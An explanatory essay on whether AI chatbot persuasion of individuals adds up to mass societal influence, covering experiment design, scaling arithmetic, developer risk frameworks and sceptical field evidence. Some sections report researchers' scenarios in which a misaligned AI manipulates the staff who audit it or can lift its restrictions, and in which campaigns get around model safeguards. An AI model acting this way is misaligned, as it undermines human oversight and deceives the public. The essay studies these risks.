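# Whether AI persuasion of individuals adds up to mass influence on society

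## What it takes for persuasion of individuals to move a society

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman 2022) borrows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as intentionally and successfully influencing another person's state of mind through communication, while that person has some freedom to resist.

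Researchers mostly study AI persuasion one participant at a time, but the public worry is about whole countries. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) report in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that scholars, governments and industry leaders fear language models will let someone manipulate public opinion, deepen polarization and automate propaganda. In one scenario, a hostile foreign actor produces so much personalized political content that confidence in democracy collapses and unrest follows.

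The claim that an AI system can change a study participant's mind could be true even if the claim that AI can change a society is false, because a good deal has to happen between the two. This difficulty is not unique to AI. Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, was already dealing with a mismatch between the results of experiments and those of surveys.

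### How researchers measure a change of mind

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a design typical of the better experiments. Participants first answer three questions about how much they agree with a policy stance, and the average of their answers is their rating, from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each participant to a text conversation with a persuader or a chat with an AI system about a neutral, non-political subject. Afterwards, everyone answers the same three questions. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for each person's first rating.

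A hypothetical example shows why the control group matters. Suppose the average score rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked to a persuader, and from 40 to 43 among those who had a neutral chat. Three of the twelve points have nothing to do with the persuader's arguments, because people answer a little differently the second time or think the question over. The remaining nine points are the effect, and it is reasonable to attribute them to the persuasive conversation because chance decided who had which conversation. The comparison with a neutral chat also removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

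Chen and colleagues showed their control group an unrelated video, and in one experiment they asked the questions again five weeks later to measure how much of the effect remained. They criticize evaluations that take the shortcut of asking raters how persuasive a message seems, because such impressions are a poor guide to whether anyone's opinion changed. They write that OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model relied mainly on these impressions.

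An average effect of five points on a 100-point opinion scale does not necessarily mean that 5 per cent of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by five points, or one person in twenty might have moved by a hundred while the rest stayed put. Even when everyone moves by the same amount, the number who change sides depends on where they started. Suppose people below 50 oppose a policy and people above 50 support it. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a uniform shift of five points towards support would convert everyone who began between 45 and 50, or 5 per cent of the population. If most people were near the ends of the scale and only 1 per cent were between 45 and 50, the same shift would convert 1 per cent.

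Uniform movement may be a realistic assumption. Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people update in the same direction and by about the same amount in response to persuasive information. If he is right, an experiment that moves opinion by several points may leave most opponents still opposed, but less strongly.

Labels add to the confusion. Hackenburg and colleagues use "percentage points" to mean steps on the 0–100 scale, and separately report the share of initial opponents who became supporters. In their charitable giving experiment, one percentage point is a penny out of a £1 bonus. Chen and colleagues code the same answers in two ways, as an average on a five-point scale and as a yes or no, where any support counts as one and opposition or indifference as zero. The second coding counts a shift from indifference to mild support as a success but does not register a shift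 from fierce to mild opposition.

The yes-or-no version is the useful one for questions about elections and majorities. The net share persuaded is the share of supporters in the group that had the conversation minus the share in the control group. It is net because each person the conversation turned against the position offsets one it won over.

Economists have a related measure, the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, set out along these lines:

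persuasion rate = (y_T − y_C) ÷ [(e_T − e_C) × (1 − y_0)]

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treated and control groups who take the action, e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message, and y_0 is the share who would have acted without it. Suppose a campaign's mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. If the mailing reached only 10 per cent of the people it was meant for, and 80 per cent of them would have voted anyway, the rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20), or one half. The mailing persuaded half of the people it reached who would not otherwise have voted. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* cautions that the usual way of estimating this rate often overstates it. The rate cannot be multiplied by the number of people contacted, because it leaves out those who never saw the message and those who already agreed.

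### Receiving and accepting

The mailing example shows the difference between reaching people and moving them, which political scientists mostly know from John Zaller. His book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) bases a theory of public opinion on the premise that people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, and hence in what they are exposed to. In his model, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. A message that appears on a person's screen has not necessarily been received, because the person has to "be exposed to and comprehend" it, in the words of the teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*.

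Two of the model's axioms together imply that a whole population is hard to persuade. One is that people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. The other is that people resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. The people who are easiest to reach therefore tend to be well equipped to resist, and those who would be most easily persuaded often don't receive the message.

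Chen and colleagues apply this distinction between receiving a message and accepting it to chatbots. An experiment that pays people to hold a conversation ensures that they receive the message, so its result measures only acceptance. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own study, where the attention of paid participants was to some degree captive, whereas a campaign has to win the attention of people who are doing something else.

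The model's third step, sampling, concerns how people answer survey questions. Zaller holds that people rarely have a fixed attitude on each issue. Instead, they form a preference when asked, drawing mostly on whatever ideas are uppermost in their minds. Participants who give a rating a minute after a conversation will therefore draw on the arguments they just heard. Some of that effect may be gone by the next week, which is a reason to ask them again later.

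In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still maintains that the core of his theory is sound, but thinks he overemphasized the kind of opinion it explains, which is the positions people state in surveys after following their political leaders. Some of these may be lip service that matters little when people vote. Other opinions hardly show in polls and are hard for leaders to shape, but matter a great deal when something provokes them. If he is right, a chatbot could change survey answers on an issue without changing the vote much.

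### The arithmetic of scale

Put together, these steps give a rough estimate of how many people a persuasion campaign would leave with a changed position:

people contacted × share who engage × net share persuaded × share of the effect that lasts

The first two factors cover what Zaller calls receiving a message, and the third covers accepting it. The fourth matters because an election or referendum may come months after the conversation.

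Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign invites 10 million people to talk to a chatbot. If 2 per cent engage, that makes 200,000 conversations. If a net 5 of every 100 people who converse adopt the promoted position, the campaign gains 10,000 people. If half of that effect lasts until it matters, 5,000 remain. Chen and colleagues do a similar calculation with actual advertising costs and response rates.

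Because the factors multiply, a tenfold change in any one of them changes the result tenfold:

| Factor changed (invented numbers) | From | To | People left persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5,000 |
| People contacted | 10 million | 100 million | 50,000 |
| Share who engage | 2% | 20% | 50,000 |
| Net share persuaded | 5 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 50,000 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 50% | 5% | 500 |

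The last row goes down rather than up because half of the effect already lasts in this example, so better retention could at most double the total. In principle, engagement could rise fiftyfold before everyone contacted was talking to the chatbot, and persuasion could rise twentyfold. The factor with the most room to grow is not necessarily the one researchers have measured most often.

The factors also have to describe the same people and the same event. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political attitudes, conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. If "engaging" in a real campaign means typing one line and leaving, the effect of a 14-minute conversation is the wrong number to use as the third factor. People who accept an invitation from a stranger's chatbot may also be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants, and multiplying the factors would not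 show that difference.

### What the product leaves out

The calculation leaves out opposing persuaders. If a rival campaign reaches as many people with equal skill, it may win back 5,000 and leave the balance where it was. Druckman remarks that researchers seldom study competition between strategic persuaders systematically, although it defines much of politics. Zaller (1991), however, extends the two steps in *Information, Values, and Opinion* to citizens who face two opposing flows of communication. Expecting the two sides to cancel out assumes that they have equally good tools, which AI might change.

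People also pass opinions on. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that every person persuaded goes on to persuade 0.2 others. The 5,000 then persuade 1,000, who persuade 200, and so on, for a total of 5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 6,250. If each persuaded 0.9 others, the total would be 50,000, as large a gain as a tenfold increase in advertising. An estimate that counts only the people who spoke to the chatbot will be too low if much of the effect comes from talk among friends and colleagues.

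The product also leaves out repetition, since it counts one conversation per person. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that a single campaign advertisement is a tiny share of anyone's lifetime exposure to political communication, so its effect can be very small even if total exposure largely determines what people think. How much repetition helps a persuader depends on whether effects add up faster than they fade. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) treats both accumulation and decay as widely held assumptions that need testing.

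Persuasion can also affect a society without reaching many people. A minister, a judge or the head of a large company can change what happens to millions, but persuading ten such people would count as only ten in the product above. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a version of this danger in which an AI system with aims its developers did not intend persuades people, including those whose job is to audit it. What is known about mass audiences has little bearing on whether that could work.

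### Elections, majorities and shared facts

How many people must be persuaded before it counts as mass influence depends on the outcome. Tipping a close election is the least demanding. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the hypothetical 5,000 could overturn a lead of just under 10,000 if they all live where the contest is close, switch sides and turn out. The effect need only last until polling day. The same 5,000 people spread over an electorate of 100 million would be 0.005 per cent of it, and the effect would almost certainly go unnoticed.

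Changing majority opinion requires persuading far more people. To lift support for a policy from 45 to 51 per cent among 50 million adults, a campaign must gain a net 3 million supporters, 600 times the number in the example. It must also keep them despite the other side's efforts.

The product does not measure a general loss of shared facts. If one set of chatbots convinces a million people that an election was fraudulent and another convinces a million doubters that it was clean, the net share persuaded is zero. But many people have changed their minds, perhaps because of false claims, and the losing side may be less willing to accept the next result. To detect this damage, researchers would have to track how accurate people's beliefs are, how far apart groups are, and how much people trust shared sources.

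Writers disagree about how much AI persuasion can move a society. Some expect it to scale because software can hold millions of skilled conversations at once, so a shortage of human labour no longer limits campaigns. Others expect scarce attention and rival persuaders to keep the effect small. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than how strongly it persuades each of them. Still others focus on the assistants that people already consult, where the user starts the conversation and the company that controls the model can decide which positions it will argue for.

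## The case that AI persuasion will scale to whole societies

Persuading someone in conversation takes a capable person's time, which limits how many people a campaign, a government or a swindler can approach this way. The argument that AI persuasion will scale starts with this limit, which AI could remove. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) point out that earlier social media bots depended on human operators or primitive text generators, while newer AI systems can write their own messages, run without breaks and could talk to millions of users at once.

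The worry predates ChatGPT. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a catalogue by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, sorted the dangers of language models into six areas, one of them malicious use. *The AI risk repository* (2024) reproduces a later version of the scheme, in which the first entry under malicious use is cheaper and more effective disinformation, marked as "observed". The scheme distinguishes disinformation, which someone spreads to mislead, from misinformation, which a model can produce without its user intending harm. Misinformation, too, can erode people's trust in shared information. But the case for mass influence depends on how many people the false claims convinced, which the "observed" label doesn't show.

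### The argument step by step

The full argument is scattered over several texts. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Skilled persuaders have always been scarce, so few people have ever had a long, well-informed conversation with one.
2. AI systems can persuade at least as well as skilled people can, far more cheaply and in a huge number of conversations at once.
3. Enough of the public will take part in those conversations.
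4. Some outcomes that affect everyone, such as close elections, turn on small shifts in opinion.
5. The shifts will last long enough to matter, and rival persuaders will not cancel them out.
6. Therefore, whoever has the best AI persuaders can change what happens to a whole society, even if the effect on each person is small.

The first five steps are empirical claims, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Proponents say most about the scarcity of persuaders, the low cost of AI and close contests, and less about whether the public will take part.

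A hypothetical election shows why the shortage of persuaders matters. A candidate who trails by one percentage point among 50 million voters, or 500,000 votes, needs just over 250,000 people to switch sides. If, as before, a conversation wins over a net 5 in every 100 people and half of the effect lasts until polling day, the candidate needs about 10 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, the median in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, they would take some 2.3 million hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for nearly 6,000 people. The researchers paid professional canvassers a base rate of £140 an hour, and at that rate the wages would exceed £300 million.

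An AI system mainly needs computing power to hold 10 million conversations. In experiments that tested both, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, so a campaign could use AI without losing persuasiveness.

The outcome in the election example also depends heavily on how many people agree to talk. If only 2 per cent of people invited accept, 10 million conversations take 500 million invitations, or ten for every voter. If the candidate is trailing by a tenth of a percentage point, one invitation per voter is enough. Small effects can therefore decide a nearly tied contest, provided the persuader knows in advance where the race will be close and reaches those voters in time.

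Defenders of the argument can reply that the channels already exist. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and that some platforms let volunteers hold two-way text conversations with voters. Campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps. An AI persuader could use these channels instead of building an audience from nothing. They make mass participation possible but not necessarily likely, because keeping someone talking for a quarter of an hour is much harder than sending them a text.

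Rival campaigns with equally capable AI may cancel each other out, so the argument also requires a reason to expect unequal access. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a campaign with the most capable AI could beat opponents who have a stronger case or more talented human advocates. This would seriously change how democracies settle disputes, but only for as long as the campaign kept its technological lead.

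### Who would persuade whom

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a more specific reason for lopsided access. A tripwire capability is one so dangerous that a developer should have strong safeguards ready before a model acquires it. One of Karnofsky's six candidates is the ability to make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, measured in votes changed or actions taken per dollar. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies such safeguards would apply to.

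At the time, both OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited using their models for political persuasion. Karnofsky worries that honest campaigns would respect the ban while unscrupulous ones got round it by bypassing the models' safeguards or stealing the models. Whoever was most willing to break the rules could then gain an advantage in elections in many democracies. The effect on each voter's choice of candidate can be small in this scenario, but it has to reach many voters and consistently favour the same side.

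Developers could remove the asymmetry by letting everyone use AI for politics, and Karnofsky thinks this may sometimes be the best response. But it would also make it easier to turn money and computing power into political power.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about a public that can no longer agree on basic facts. In their scenario, many groups spread falsehoods tailored to each recipient. Some people believe them, while others stop trusting mainstream sources and retreat into circles of like-minded people, which makes it harder to cooperate on shared problems. No single group has to win, and few people need to adopt any particular false belief. But the distrust must be very widespread, and people who distrust everything must be slow to find sources that deserve their trust.

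The same overview makes a much stronger claim, that people's beliefs might come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they interact with most. Hendrycks and colleagues connect this to AI companions. When they wrote, hundreds of thousands of people were already paying for chatbots marketed as friends or lovers, and whoever controls such a chatbot could use what it learns about its users to mislead them. An experiment with a single conversation between strangers can't confirm or refute a claim about the effects of a relationship lasting years.

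Governments could also use AI to narrow what their citizens believe. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a "fact-checking" AI that corrects most common misconceptions but gives false answers about a few sensitive subjects, such as a country's human rights violations. People would trust the false answers because the system is generally accurate. A government using AI this way would need to reach nearly everyone, but it would have less need to be highly persuasive because it could silence its competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that persuasion combined with surveillance and autonomous weapons could let a small group hold on to power permanently, though it is hard to tell how much persuasion would contribute.

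*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a slower process, which it calls epistemic erosion, that may involve no persuader. Recommendation systems give each person a different picture of the world, realistic fakes make checking harder, and people make many small decisions that seem sensible at the time. The damage comes from the combination of these effects, and no single AI product is responsible. This may be right, but it is difficult to test. A study that finds one chatbot harmless would not refute the claim, and a general loss of trust could have many causes besides AI.

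Two of these scenarios, a flood of competing falsehoods and a government monopoly on information, are close to opposites, though Hendrycks and colleagues think either could leave people with fewer sources to trust. They acknowledge that some of the catastrophes in their overview are incompatible with each other and that some are more likely than others. They take a risk-management approach, trying to identify what could go wrong before it does. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely mass persuasion is.

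### An AI system with aims of its own

In all these cases, the danger comes from what people do with AI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this misuse from misalignment, in which a model uses its abilities harmfully without anyone intending it. The paper lists persuasion and manipulation as one of nine dangerous capabilities. A model with this capability can shape people's beliefs, even convincing them of falsehoods, and get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, including unethical things.

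Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Evaluators then do not have to guess anyone's motives, but they still have to judge what is sufficient, and Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous abilities at once. Influencing a society might take both the ability to persuade individuals and what they call political strategy, the ability to plan among many actors in a complicated social setting. A model could be very persuasive and still be poor at working out whom to persuade.

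Karnofsky mentions that a misaligned AI system might try to manipulate either large numbers of users or only the employees who can remove its restrictions. If it targeted the public, it would need people's attention and would meet opposition, as a human campaign does. Employees who work with the system already pay attention to it. It would have to persuade only a few of them, but strongly enough that they broke rules they were responsible for enforcing.

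*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes an extreme case, "super-persuasion", which is the ability to convince most people of any viewpoint in a single conversation. Developers might produce it by training models to persuade, or it might emerge as the underlying skills improve. Any conversation with such a model would be dangerous by default, and a company using one internally would have to drastically restrict the flow of information. This is speculation about much more advanced systems. In 2024, Karnofsky thought it unclear whether extreme persuasive abilities would ever emerge, and he proposed his cost-effectiveness measure partly as an early warning of them.

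Experts disagree about how much these dangers matter. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) includes an expert survey on several scenarios and attributes differences in how experts ranked them to different judgements of how well persuasion works in different settings. If this explanation is correct, better measurements could settle part of the disagreement. The paper also proposes tests for measuring the threat, but its own first experiments involved only language models, not human participants.

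### From winning a conversation to moving a population

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats high success rates in changing opinions as a substantial risk of "societal-level manipulation". In its experiment on reversing attitudes, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 82.6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both reached 98.8 per cent. These rates do not measure how many people would enter such a dialogue, and the report's definition of persuasion covers changes in the opinions of other AI models as well as those of people.

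Even when AI beats expert debaters in a controlled experiment, we still need to compare it with the methods campaigns use, because few voters ever talk to a champion debater. Chen and colleagues made that comparison and found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were paying attention. With the expense of getting that attention included, they estimated that AI costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. By this estimate, a campaign with a fixed budget would persuade 1.4 to 2.1 times as many people with AI, if it could find enough people willing to talk.

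Chen and colleagues doubted that AI persuasion could scale, because traditional methods were much easier to scale in 2025. Karnofsky's threshold is a "dramatic" improvement in cost-effectiveness, and an improvement of at most twofold, on a limited scale, probably falls short of that. However, the models in those experiments are now old, and more persuasive models or cheaper ways of starting a conversation could change the estimate.

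Karnofsky's measure, cost per vote, is more useful than a contest with human experts because it can cover the whole process, including reaching people who ignore the message. The test he sketches would cover only part of that process. Professional persuaders would design the best AI strategy they could, and researchers would compare it with traditional methods on recruited volunteers. Unless the researchers add the cost of finding an audience, they will measure only the cost of persuading people who are already listening.

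AI doesn't need to be better than a human in conversation to influence a population, because a large enough audience can make up for weaker persuasion. The experiments against human experts still strengthen the argument for scale, because they show that mass-produced persuasion need not be bad. But they don't establish how large the audience would be, which matters far more.

### Where developers set the danger level

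AI companies have had to decide how much persuasiveness is too much, and two of the largest have moved in opposite directions. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued in 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each from low to critical. By April 2025 its recent models had risen to "medium" on persuasion, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

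That month, OpenAI took persuasion out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To qualify for tracking, a risk must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
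- The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition.
- It is new, in that nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost without frontier AI.
- It takes effect immediately, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but does not go through them one by one. The definition of severe harm is an obvious obstacle, because a manipulated election need not kill anyone and nobody knows how to put its cost in dollars. Damage to public debate also tends to build up slowly, which leaves time to respond. The novelty requirement is less of an obstacle, because a large enough fall in cost counts as new, and Karnofsky's tripwire measures a fall in cost.

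Shevlane and colleagues would reach a different verdict under their own definition of extreme risk, which includes serious disruption of the social and political order, such as a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, as well as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Karnofsky looked for threats that could plausibly cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He admitted that the harm from a manipulated election is hard to quantify but kept persuasion on his list, judging the harm at least plausibly large enough. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a catastrophe, which persuasion experiments cannot resolve.

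OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions at the level of society, and moved it to other policies. These include a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and support for standards and state laws on labelling where digital content comes from. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, or as a matter for its usage rules. Others thought the change was a mistake. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion as a research category, the label it uses for risks that need more study but do not yet qualify for tracking.

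The objection has some force, because a usage ban restrains only customers who follow the rules or whom OpenAI catches breaking them. The ban does not commit OpenAI to measuring each new model's persuasiveness before release, or to holding a model back if the result is alarming.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. These levels are thresholds beyond which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. A model crosses it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if severe harm could reasonably result beyond what would occur in a world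 without generative AI.

This is a demanding standard, because a change of opinion alone would not meet it. It is also vague, because Google gives no figure for a substantial change and says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Google DeepMind (2026) measures how well its models manipulate people and how readily they try. In its experiments, an AI system steers some participants, explicitly or not, while others have no AI, and the researchers look for changes in behaviour as well as attitudes. The experiments do not measure how hard it is to reach people outside the study.

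For models that cross the manipulation threshold, Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It argues that more expensive security would slow innovation too much to be justified, because manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. Karnofsky thought that if extreme persuasion ever had to be restricted, developers would need to stop determined states from stealing the models.

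## The case that attention and competition keep mass influence small

A sceptic can accept the experiments in which chatbots changed people's minds and still expect AI to have little effect on public opinion. On this view, AI persuaders compete for attention that is already scarce, and each side can win back what the other gains.

### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that an ordinary message with a huge audience usually has more effect than a highly persuasive message with an ordinary audience. Its author, Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, reasons that high-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. Tappin accepts that AI can persuade, having also worked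 on the experiments in which AI beat elite debaters.

Suppose an AI-tailored message wins over a net 6 of every 100 people who see it, but only 10,000 people do, so it gains 600 supporters. A mediocre video wins over a net 2 in every 100 but reaches a million people, so it gains 20,000. Better persuasion alone could not close this gap, because the tailored message would gain only 10,000 supporters even if it converted everyone who saw it. It could match the video by reaching about 333,000 people at the same 6% rate.

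The argument can also be put in terms of variance. Reach and persuasiveness multiply, so their logarithms add:

log(people persuaded) = log(reach) + log(net share persuaded)

Suppose a message's impact is its reach multiplied by its persuasiveness, and that the two are unrelated across messages. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten in reach and a factor of two in persuasiveness, their variances in base-10 logarithms are 1 and about 0.09. Reach then accounts for roughly 92 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of impact, and persuasiveness for the other 8 per cent.

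AI's advantage over people looks modest on this scale. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved opinions by 12.9 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly recruited laypeople and 8.3 for elite debaters. AI's effect was therefore less than three times that of the laypeople and about one and a half times that of the debaters.

The argument is weaker in some situations. It describes how much existing messages differ, not what a campaign can change. A party that has already contacted every voter on its list can't increase its reach, but it might still double its persuasiveness. A large audience also does little for a campaign if everyone in it already agrees. Reach and persuasiveness may also be related. If people share what convinces them, a persuasive message reaches more people. For chatbots the relationship is probably the reverse, since fifteen minutes of argument persuades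 more than a slogan but far fewer people will sit through it.

Persuasive AI also needs access to the platforms people use. Hackenburg and colleagues expect authentication and verification to become stricter as AI becomes more powerful, which would make some targets hard to reach. They are less confident that people will protect themselves by dismissing arguments they recognize as machine-made. So far, studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

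### More false stories for the same readers

A similar argument to the one about attention appears in the debate over misinformation. Generative AI makes false stories cheaper to produce, but this matters only if a shortage of them was limiting misinformation. They were already cheap, and most of those in circulation go unnoticed. There is little reason to think many people want false stories and cannot find them, because the details of a story matter less than the broad narrative it supports. Someone convinced that an election was stolen can find articles saying so without AI, and one more is unlikely to make much difference.

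The record of earlier scares supports the sceptics. After the 2016 US presidential election, public attention turned to Russian accounts on social media. Later research found that these accounts supplied a tiny share of the information people saw, and that exposure to them was not associated with changes in attitudes or voting. This finding cannot rule out a small effect, but it does not fit the idea that the accounts swayed large numbers of voters.

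Generative AI revived the same fear. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on why the worst predictions about AI and elections did not come true, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. In a large survey of AI researchers, 79 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. These figures measure worry, and AI researchers have no special expertise in how voters decide. But elections held when models were weaker are limited evidence about the models campaigns can use now.

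In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez expect that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that durable change in public opinion will remain difficult at scale. They think AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform them. Their forecast has two exceptions. AI helps groups with few resources produce content and monitor others, and governments that control its development may build their preferred narratives into it.

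The argument from abundant supply works better for articles and images than for conversations. False stories were plentiful before AI, but there were few skilled persuaders with time to answer every objection. Campaigns have paid people to hold such conversations, and the results help in judging whether more conversations would matter.

### What 49 field experiments found

Some of the best evidence comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which combines 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones by Kalla and Broockman. In a typical experiment, a real campaign picks the voters it wants to persuade, then contacts a randomly selected group of them by mail, by phone or at the door. Researchers compare the candidate choices of this group with those of the remaining voters. Because the election is real, both groups also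 hear from the news, the opposing party and other voters.

Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact in American general elections had an average persuasive effect of zero, in 40 earlier experiments and in nine of their own. They ran the nine in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a door-to-door canvassing organization that they advised without pay. They had found surprisingly little precise evidence on personal contact, which one would expect to persuade best, and their experiments increased it more than tenfold. Their best guess for the effect of television and online advertising is also zero, though they had less evidence for it.

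Their explanation starts with two ways a campaign might persuade. It can tell voters something new, or it can make them think more about something they already know. Shortly before a general election there is little scope for either. Voters have had weeks of news coverage and have absorbed what they care to retain. Each candidate's party tells most of them how to vote, and fewer voters than in the past hold views that pull them away from their own party. From this Kalla and Broockman derive different predictions for different contests:

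| Contest | Party labels on the ballot? | Contact long before the vote | Contact close to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election | Yes | Persuades, but fades before election day | Unlikely to persuade |
| Primary election | No | Persuades, but may fade | Persuades |
| Ballot measure | No | Persuades, but may fade | Persuades |

The results mostly fit. Campaigns had meaningful effects in primaries and on ballot measures. In general elections, early contact often seemed to work when researchers measured its effect immediately, but the effect was gone by election day. The same tactics usually failed when campaigns used them in the last couple of months.

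Persuasion could last until election day in one exceptional case, when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and opponents invested heavily in finding voters who might defect over those positions. Working America ran early experiments to find which voters responded, then concentrated on those groups. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman 2017) reports that in one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with targeting based on polls, experience and intuition.

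This exception matters for whether AI persuasion can scale. Working America needed considerable money and skill to find its persuadable voters, and software could make the search much cheaper by running thousands of trial conversations and recording who changed their minds. However, the method found such voters only in some elections, and a cheaper search wouldn't help if there were none to find.

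The average effect of zero concerns the choice between candidates in a country where party loyalty is strong, so it may not hold for other kinds of persuasion. Kalla and Broockman also say that campaigns may still matter through the positions candidates take, the press coverage they get and the supporters they persuade to turn out. Attitudes to issues seem easier to change. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier field experiments by Kalla and Broockman in which long doorstep conversations durably reduced prejudice. A referendum on an unfamiliar subject is therefore a more promising target for an AI persuader than a presidential election.

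### Whether rival campaigns cancel out

Two rival campaigns that use the same AI model equally well may simply win back the voters they lose to each other. If campaigns A and B hold n_A and n_B conversations, and net shares p_A and p_B of the people they talk to move their way, A's overall gain is

(n_A × p_A) − (n_B × p_B)

which is zero if the two products are equal. But having the same software does not make them equal. Say A can afford 1.2 million conversations and B can afford 1 million, and human callers persuade a net 1 person in every 100. A finishes 2,000 people ahead. If AI raises the rate to 5 in 100 for both campaigns, A's lead grows to 10,000. Better persuasion on both sides enlarges whatever advantage one of them already had, so cancellation requires the campaigns to be roughly equal in money and audience too.

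The formula also assumes that a conversation has the same effect whether or not the voter hears from the other side, which is probably false. Kalla and Broockman cite experiments on framing, which means stressing one aspect of an issue over others. Framing effects shrink and often disappear when people hear both sides, because they have then been reminded of every consideration they find relevant. The effects of new facts seem to be more robust. In another experiment they cite, information about the substance of a choice changed people's attitudes, but further emphasis did little once people had that information.

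AI persuaders rely heavily on information, so competition might weaken them less than it weakens slogans. Hackenburg and colleagues' results offer some support for this. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. But knowing about an issue differs from having just heard a skilled opponent. Each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader, so they measure how far AI moves people when no other persuader argues the opposing side.

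Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out does not explain why the field experiments found no average effect. An opposing campaign doesn't know which voters were randomly assigned to be contacted, so its replies reach both groups equally and don't change the difference between them. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the contacts had no average effect to cancel. This is a bigger problem for an AI campaign than an equally matched rival would be, because even a party that got persuasive AI a year before its opponents would still have to show that one more conversation changes anything in the last weeks of a general election.

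Three replies to the cancellation argument deserve attention, and they fare differently.

Access to AI may be unequal, as the argument for scale assumes. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if all customers had equal access, the companies that build the models could still favour one side. But cheap persuasion might instead narrow existing gaps by letting small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. Which effect is larger will depend on prices and rules, which persuasion experiments don't measure.

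Timing can also prevent equal campaigns from offsetting each other, as when one makes a damaging claim on the eve of the vote and the other needs two days to answer it. AI could shorten the delay, but the reply would still have to reach the people who heard the claim. The field experiments suggest that this danger is greater in primaries and referendums, where late contact does persuade people, than in general elections, where it rarely does.

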